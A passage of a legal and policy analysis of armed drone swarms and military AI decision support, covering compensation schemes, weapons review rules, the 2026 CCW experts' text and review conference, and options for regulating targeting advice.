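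Matthias points out that when an accident is nobody's fault, society already shares the cost through taxes and insurance. But in war, the victims often belong to a different society from the people who launched the weapon. War torts would make the state that used the weapon pay. They suit the van case especially well, because the families would have to show only that the swarm killed their relatives.

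Under Crootof's scheme, a state can pay for a strike without anyone being condemned for it, and a rich state might treat the payments as an ordinary expense of war. But Crootof presents the scheme as an addition to criminal law. Enforcement is a more serious obstacle, since a state that denies a strike is unlikely to pay for it. If states had to pay only for harm caused by autonomous weapons, they would also have a reason to claim that an operator had approved every strike. Crootof's later proposal covers civilian harm in war more generally, which would remove that incentive but cost states much more.

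**Duties on makers** would cover the people who wrote the van's tracking and guidance rules. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants companies to be liable, and objects that the latest text by government experts gives them no responsibility. A duty only to disclose faults would be weak, because by Sparrow's reasoning a maker who warns the buyer passes the responsibility to the buyer. For a swarm, makers should also have to test their modules together and record which version each drone carries.

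Lawmakers would have to decide which makers to include. According to The Insider, Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed its Jetson Orin, a civilian computer that costs several hundred dollars. The company denied selling it in Russia and said it couldn't track resales. It would make more sense to hold liable whoever trained the computer to attack propane tanks.

Programmers who write swarm software may be hard to find or sue. The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026) describes a small freelance group that used Anthropic's AI coding tool to develop software for an attack swarm. Anthropic found that eight of the nine accounts linked to the group did only ordinary freelance work, and it could not verify the developers' claim that they had Russian state funding. Victims would be better off if the state that used such a swarm had to compensate them first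 and then recover what it could from the programmers.

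## Rules for each category, and where swarms fall

Compensation comes after a strike, but most other rules apply earlier, when an army develops, buys or launches a system. Several of them depend on whether the system counts as an autonomous weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I binds the states that joined the protocol, and Directive 3000.09 binds the US Defense Department. The rest have no legal force. They include a text that government experts agreed in September 2026 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the American Political Declaration on military AI (2023), the blueprint from the summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) (2024), and UN General Assembly resolution 79/239 (2024).

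| Instrument | AWS | AI-DSS | Armed swarm that can attack only targets its operator has named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Legal review | Disputed | Legal review, as for any new weapon |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023 text) | Senior review, with exemptions | Outside, unless part of a weapon system | Covered, but exempt from senior review |
| CCW experts' text | Covered, if lethal | Outside | Outside |
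| Political Declaration, REAIM blueprint, resolution 79/239 | Covered | Covered | Covered |

### Legal review and the American directive

Article 36 applies to new weapons of every kind, so an army has to review an armed swarm whatever its class, but the class affects what reviewers look for. If the swarm waits for named targets, they would mainly examine how it carries out an order. If it searches an area, they would also examine how it recognises targets.

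The dispute over advisory software is whether it counts as a "means or method of warfare" and therefore needs a legal review. Blanchard and Bruun report the ICRC's view that software built into a weapon platform is part of a means, and that software that influences how weapons are used is a method. On this view, Maven needs a review, and so does an unarmed swarm that finds targets for artillery. The argument makes sense for software that ranks targets, but the test needs a limit because a weather forecast could also influence how weapons are used. States have not yet addressed the question systematically.

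The article does not bind Türkiye or the United States, which are not parties to the protocol, although the American military reviews its weapons under its own policy.

Directive 3000.09 adds a second review in the United States. Under the 2023 text, three senior officials have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and a slightly different group of three has to approve it before troops receive it. The deputy secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

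- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, as long as they have no mode designed to work as an AWS
- supervised AWS that defend a base or a crewed vehicle against sudden or massed attacks, and that target only objects
- supervised AWS that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, again only against objects
- AWS that use non-lethal, non-kinetic means such as jamming against objects

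A swarm that normally waits for named targets but searches an area when its link fails has an autonomous mode, so the condition about modes means it needs senior review. The defensive exemptions are looser because they depend on purpose. A supervised swarm protecting an uncrewed ship could be exempt, but the same drones sent inland would not be. Patriot's automatic mode seems to fit the exemption for defending bases, which suggests that a defensive purpose does not guarantee low risk.

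The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, so a swarm of scout drones needs no senior review, even if it strongly influences an attack. These provisions may change, since the department had until 3 September 2026 to update the directive.

### Commitments that cover advice

Decision support falls mainly under commitments that no court can enforce. According to Blanchard and Bruun, resolution 79/239 and the REAIM blueprint reflect agreement that the law of armed conflict applies to both categories and that legal responsibility stays with people. Under the more practical Political Declaration, endorsing states should test their systems, train users to guard against automation bias, and have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses. Such training is relevant to CENTCOM, where some staff reportedly expected Maven to detect outdated intelligence. But a state can endorse the declaration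 without showing that it trained its staff.

The UN Secretary-General has also been collecting views on military AI. In its April 2025 submission, the ICRC warned that decision support could weaken the judgements that the law requires people to make in context. A group of researchers sent a submission that dealt only with decision support.

These instruments avoid the classification problem because they cover military AI in general, which includes a swarm whether it advises or attacks. But they are so general that none specifies how many strikes a commander may let a swarm make, or how long an approval lasts.

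### Suppliers' terms

AI companies can set their own rules by contract, as Anthropic did when it restricted the Pentagon's use of Claude in fully autonomous lethal weapons. That restriction roughly matches the division between onboard autonomy and decision support.

The match is inexact because the restriction concerned "fully" autonomous weapons. A swarm that attacks unless a supervisor stops it is an AWS under the American directive, but a buyer could argue that it isn't fully autonomous. The use of a product can also vary with each order. A language model might, for example, turn a commander's spoken order into tasks for 20 drones. The model supports a human decision if the order names a truck, but it helps run an autonomous attack if the order is to clear a valley. The supplier would need to see the orders to know how the army was using its product, and an army is unlikely to show them.

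A company can also change its terms, and a ministry can switch suppliers, so contract terms supplement public rules but are a poor replacement for them.

### The experts' text of September 2026

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts spent 30 days in formal meetings from 2024 to 2026 on a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised during the process. The group adopted the final text by consensus. The chair gave the date of adoption as Friday 4 September in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, but the session ran into Saturday morning because the delegates had agreed to "stop the clock". According to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), the agreement covered 128 countries.

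The text describes what a lethal autonomous weapon system is, affirms that international humanitarian law applies, and requires human judgement and control to ensure compliance with it. It also lists measures to reduce risk and preserve accountability. It creates no new legal duties. Before the text was adopted, Türkiye stated for the record that even the paragraphs with the word "must" only reflect obligations each state already has.

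Several states wanted the text to include more. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among those that insisted on late changes. The final version dropped references to design and development, to ethics, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also narrowed the scope from international law in general to humanitarian law. Austria complained that important paragraphs were deleted at the last minute. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised draft dated 3 September, the day before the final session.

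The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had called the requirements of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability essential, and argued that they turned the ban on indiscriminate attacks into something engineers could apply. It also proposed to ban weapons triggered by the presence of people and to limit the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, a limit that earlier drafts had contained. The July draft included neither provision.

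Losing the predictability requirement matters more for swarms than for most weapons, because a swarm can behave in ways that surprise even people who know each drone's rules. The loss may be smaller than it looks, since the remaining measures, according to In den Bosch, rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. A state could read this as requiring tests of the whole swarm with drones missing and links cut, but it could also decide that a briefing on how one drone works is enough. The deleted words would have made the second reading harder to defend.

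### The November conference

The experts left the next step to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November 2026. By September, 76 states had called for negotiations on binding rules. They included 70 parties to the convention, a majority of its members, but the CCW decides by consensus. In October, 163 states in a General Assembly committee supported a resolution calling for the negotiation of an instrument.

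Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol in their joint statement, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed starting talks on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). The United States and Russia opposed binding rules. In September, Russia had told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should decide how to exercise human control.

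The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. According to the Turkish broadcaster A News, a group of experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations had refused to accept "negotiate", Yeni Şafak reported, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Both judgements are reasonable, because the group has its first mandate to produce an instrument rather than only elements of one, but any state that objects to making it binding can still block it in 2028. The conference has added no restriction on any weapon, so the experts' text matters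 mainly as the likely starting point for the new work.

### Is the weapon the drone or the group?

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as "a functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components". The June 2026 draft kept "one or more weapons". A whole swarm can therefore count as one system, as can a single drone that carries its own sensors, software and warhead.

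The word "combination" matters most when the drones are specialised. For example, scouts might recognise targets but carry no weapons, while the armed drones can only fly to a position that a scout sends them. Together they are an autonomous weapon, but a reviewer who examined them one by one would not find one, because no drone could identify, select and engage a target alone. The same wording could cover Maven if engineers let it cue an artillery battery automatically, though the draft has no test for how closely the parts must work together to be "functionally integrated".

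Counting a swarm as one system affects another provision of the draft, under which states should limit "the number of engagements that LAWS can undertake autonomously". With a limit of three per system, a swarm of 25 drones may make three attacks if it counts as one system, or 75 if each drone counts separately. A commander could comply with either reading, so a future instrument would need to specify which applies and what happens to the limit when jamming splits the group.

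A swarm of unarmed scout drones falls outside the description unless reviewers treat it as part of the artillery it guides.

### Does one activation cover many attacks?

A limit on the number of engagements implies that one activation may lead to several. The harder problem is whether a commander can satisfy the law for all of them at once, which the ICRC requires at activation, when each attack begins.

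Aurel Sari, a professor of international law, disputes this in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). He divides the duty to verify a target into four parts:

1. gathering information about it
2. assessing whether the information is reliable
3. deciding that a thing of this kind is a lawful target
4. confirming that this particular object is such a thing

If a person picks a truck before launch, people can complete all four. If a swarm searches farmland for rocket launchers, its commander can complete the third in advance, because launchers are military objects. The fourth has to wait until a drone finds something, which could be an ice-cream van, in Sari's example. Sari concludes that the duty continues after activation and that the machine then performs part of it.

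He also finds a tension in the ICRC's position. The ICRC wants attackers to keep gathering and analysing information during an attack, where feasible. If the attack begins at activation and no person intervenes, only the machine can do this.

This is a strong objection to the idea that a commander can finish verifying a target that nobody has found yet. It does not establish that a commander may leave the fourth part to any machine that can attempt it. Sari also accepts a threshold, which requires the operator to be able to anticipate how the system will perform the task and to account for it afterwards. He took it from the draft's requirements of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The experts deleted those requirements ten days after his article appeared.

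He sees three ways for a system to comply after activation. It can hand control back to a person, which he considers self-defeating because it is slow. It can make the legal assessments itself, though current technology can't assess proportionality. Or it can break off any attack that would require a judgement beyond its abilities, for instance if civilians or civilian property are at risk.

The only realistic option for a swarm out of radio contact is to break off the attack. A second drone could check for people near the target before the first one attacks, which isn't possible with a lone weapon. But if both drones use the same model, they may overlook the same people. An operator can therefore start many attacks with one activation, but can't have the evidence for each of them when activating the swarm.

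### Does reassignment count as human intervention?

When drone C takes over from drone B, the software makes the change. Neither this change nor a message from another drone can count as intervention by an operator under the American directive, which defines an operator as "[a] person who operates a platform or weapon system" (Sari 2026). The important question is whether an earlier human choice still covers the new task.

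The CCW chair addressed part of this before the adoption, according to an automatic United Nations transcript that is not an official record. He distinguished two things that people may decide in advance:

- **A class of targets.** If the system determines which objects within the class to attack, it is a lethal autonomous weapon.
- **A "specific group of targets".** This means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as "a particular formation that the personnel identified". A system limited to such a group falls outside the description.

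On this reading, if a swarm loses a drone and the rest redivide an approved column of trucks among themselves, they stay within the group, but a drone that leaves the column for a similar truck on another road has selected a target from a class.

The chair's example is less strict than requiring the operator to look at each vehicle. An officer who identifies a formation on a radar screen may not know that its fourth vehicle is an ambulance. Humanitarian law still protects the ambulance, but a swarm built to attack only formations like this one would not be subject to the extra safeguards for autonomous weapons.

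The chair also said that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole description, so a system is classified by what it can do, whatever its purpose or main function. A swarm that can search an area by itself therefore remains a lethal autonomous weapon even when its operator names every target. Classing Patriot by its automatic mode follows the same principle. In practice, it is unclear whether a swarm is still "capable of" searching for targets if its maker has locked that function behind a password, and deleting the code would be more convincing evidence that it is not.

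Even a swarm that fits the description faces few limits on reassignment. Under the December draft, states should ensure that a weapon's mission parameters "cannot significantly be modified by the system without human intervention", but the draft doesn't define "mission parameters" or "significantly". A swarm would need human intervention to switch to a new truck if the target counts as a parameter, and to delay its arrival by a long time if the arrival time also counts.

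In September, Türkiye said it does not read the corresponding paragraph as ruling out autonomous functions, including for navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a person authorised earlier. An army that took this view could authorise all reassignment before launch, and the limit would then restrict almost nothing. A future instrument could prevent this by listing the changes that end an approval.

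### SIPRI's three options for decision support

The CCW work concerns weapons, so it largely excludes a swarm's advice to its operator. Blanchard and Bruun set out three options for handling decision support internationally. They think the similarities and differences between the classes could justify any of the three, and that the choice will depend on political and institutional appetite.

**Including AI-DSS in the talks on autonomous weapons** would in principle suit swarms best, because the same ranking can mislead an operator and direct a drone, and one group of experts could set requirements for both uses. The December draft offers a starting point, since it already asks states to provide understandable interfaces and reduce automation bias. But the CCW experts removed the word "identify" from their description in May 2025 and put it back in December. The group needs consensus and moves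 slowly, so it might achieve less if it also had to define decision support, and states that oppose binding rules would have another subject to dispute.

**A separate process for AI-DSS** could deal with outdated databases, reviewers' workload and the use of personal data, which have little to do with a missile's guidance. If states chose a forum other than the CCW, the process could also avoid the CCW's consensus rule. Swarms would then come under two sets of rules. One might require the operator's map to show how uncertain each label is, and the other might set a minimum confidence for attack, even though both figures come from the same score. The swarm that waits for named targets could be covered by neither process, because the weapons experts would regard it as under human direction and the decision-support experts would regard it as a weapon. States could prevent this by agreeing that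 any system that serves as both decision support and a weapon must satisfy both sets of rules.

The option of **no specific approach to AI-DSS** would leave decision support to existing law and to commitments like the Political Declaration. Governments would not have to classify each function of a swarm. This may be the most likely result, since the new mandate covers only lethal autonomous weapons. By the end of 2028, there might then be detailed rules for a swarm's attacks but no specific rules for the map its operator uses to decide whether to stop them.

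Blanchard and Bruun recommend that states consider whether they need a dedicated process, and that any work on decision support draw on what the weapons talks have learned about human oversight. For swarms, the weapons talks would also have to learn from the work on decision support. The weapons experts have said little about whether a supervisor's information comes from the machine being supervised, and after 21 November 2026 they have two years to address the question.
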